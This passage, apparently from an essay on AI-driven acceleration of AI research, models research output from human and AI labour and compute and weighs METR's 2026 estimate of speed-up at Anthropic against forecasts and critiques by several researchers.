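L = H + A × K<sub>inf</sub>/c

where H is the number of human researchers, A the efficiency of the algorithms, K<sub>inf</sub> the compute used to run AI researchers, and c the compute that one of them needed at the start. Each improvement in A provides more researchers from the same chips, which no hiring budget can do.

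The laboratory then has to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments. If AI systems do nearly all the work, doubling the chips doubles both inputs and so doubles research effort, whatever σ is, while adding one more person has almost no effect. AI researchers could therefore end a shortage of talent and make compute more valuable.

People may remain scarce for a while, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many different tasks, some of which only people can do. Better technology lets AI do more work per chip and reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, making AI more efficient at the tasks it already does helps less and less while people still have to do the rest. The model omits the compute needed for experiments by design, so it can't show whether that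 would be the next bottleneck.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

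In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (Raising 2 to the power 0.8 gives about the same number.) The result surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

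The estimate is very uncertain. METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the report most relevant to compute.

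A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks the calculation into steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments. With equal weights under Cobb-Douglas and no extra compute, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
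3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about twelvefold, which is consistent with this. The same logic explains why *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier estimate, found that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster.

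These figures can't settle the argument between Epoch AI and Davidson. Improving algorithms three times as fast on fixed compute takes 9 times as much labour if ρ is 0, 12 times as much if it is −0.2 and 22 times as much if it is −0.4. All three values of ρ remain possible because the speed-up is so uncertain and there are only informal reports of how much labour AI adds. A threefold speed-up is also below even the ceiling of 5.7 that Epoch AI's figure implies.

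Compute for research may not have stayed fixed, either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If both inputs rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the growth in research effort on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives. Also, the extra compute was worth buying partly because AI had made it more useful.

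About seven weeks before METR's report appeared, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress could keep accelerating without growth in compute or human staff only if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the actual increase had been about 9% per point since coding agents came into use, and found signs that it was rising. On that estimate, AI was already speeding up research, but laboratories still needed more chips or more people for the acceleration to continue.
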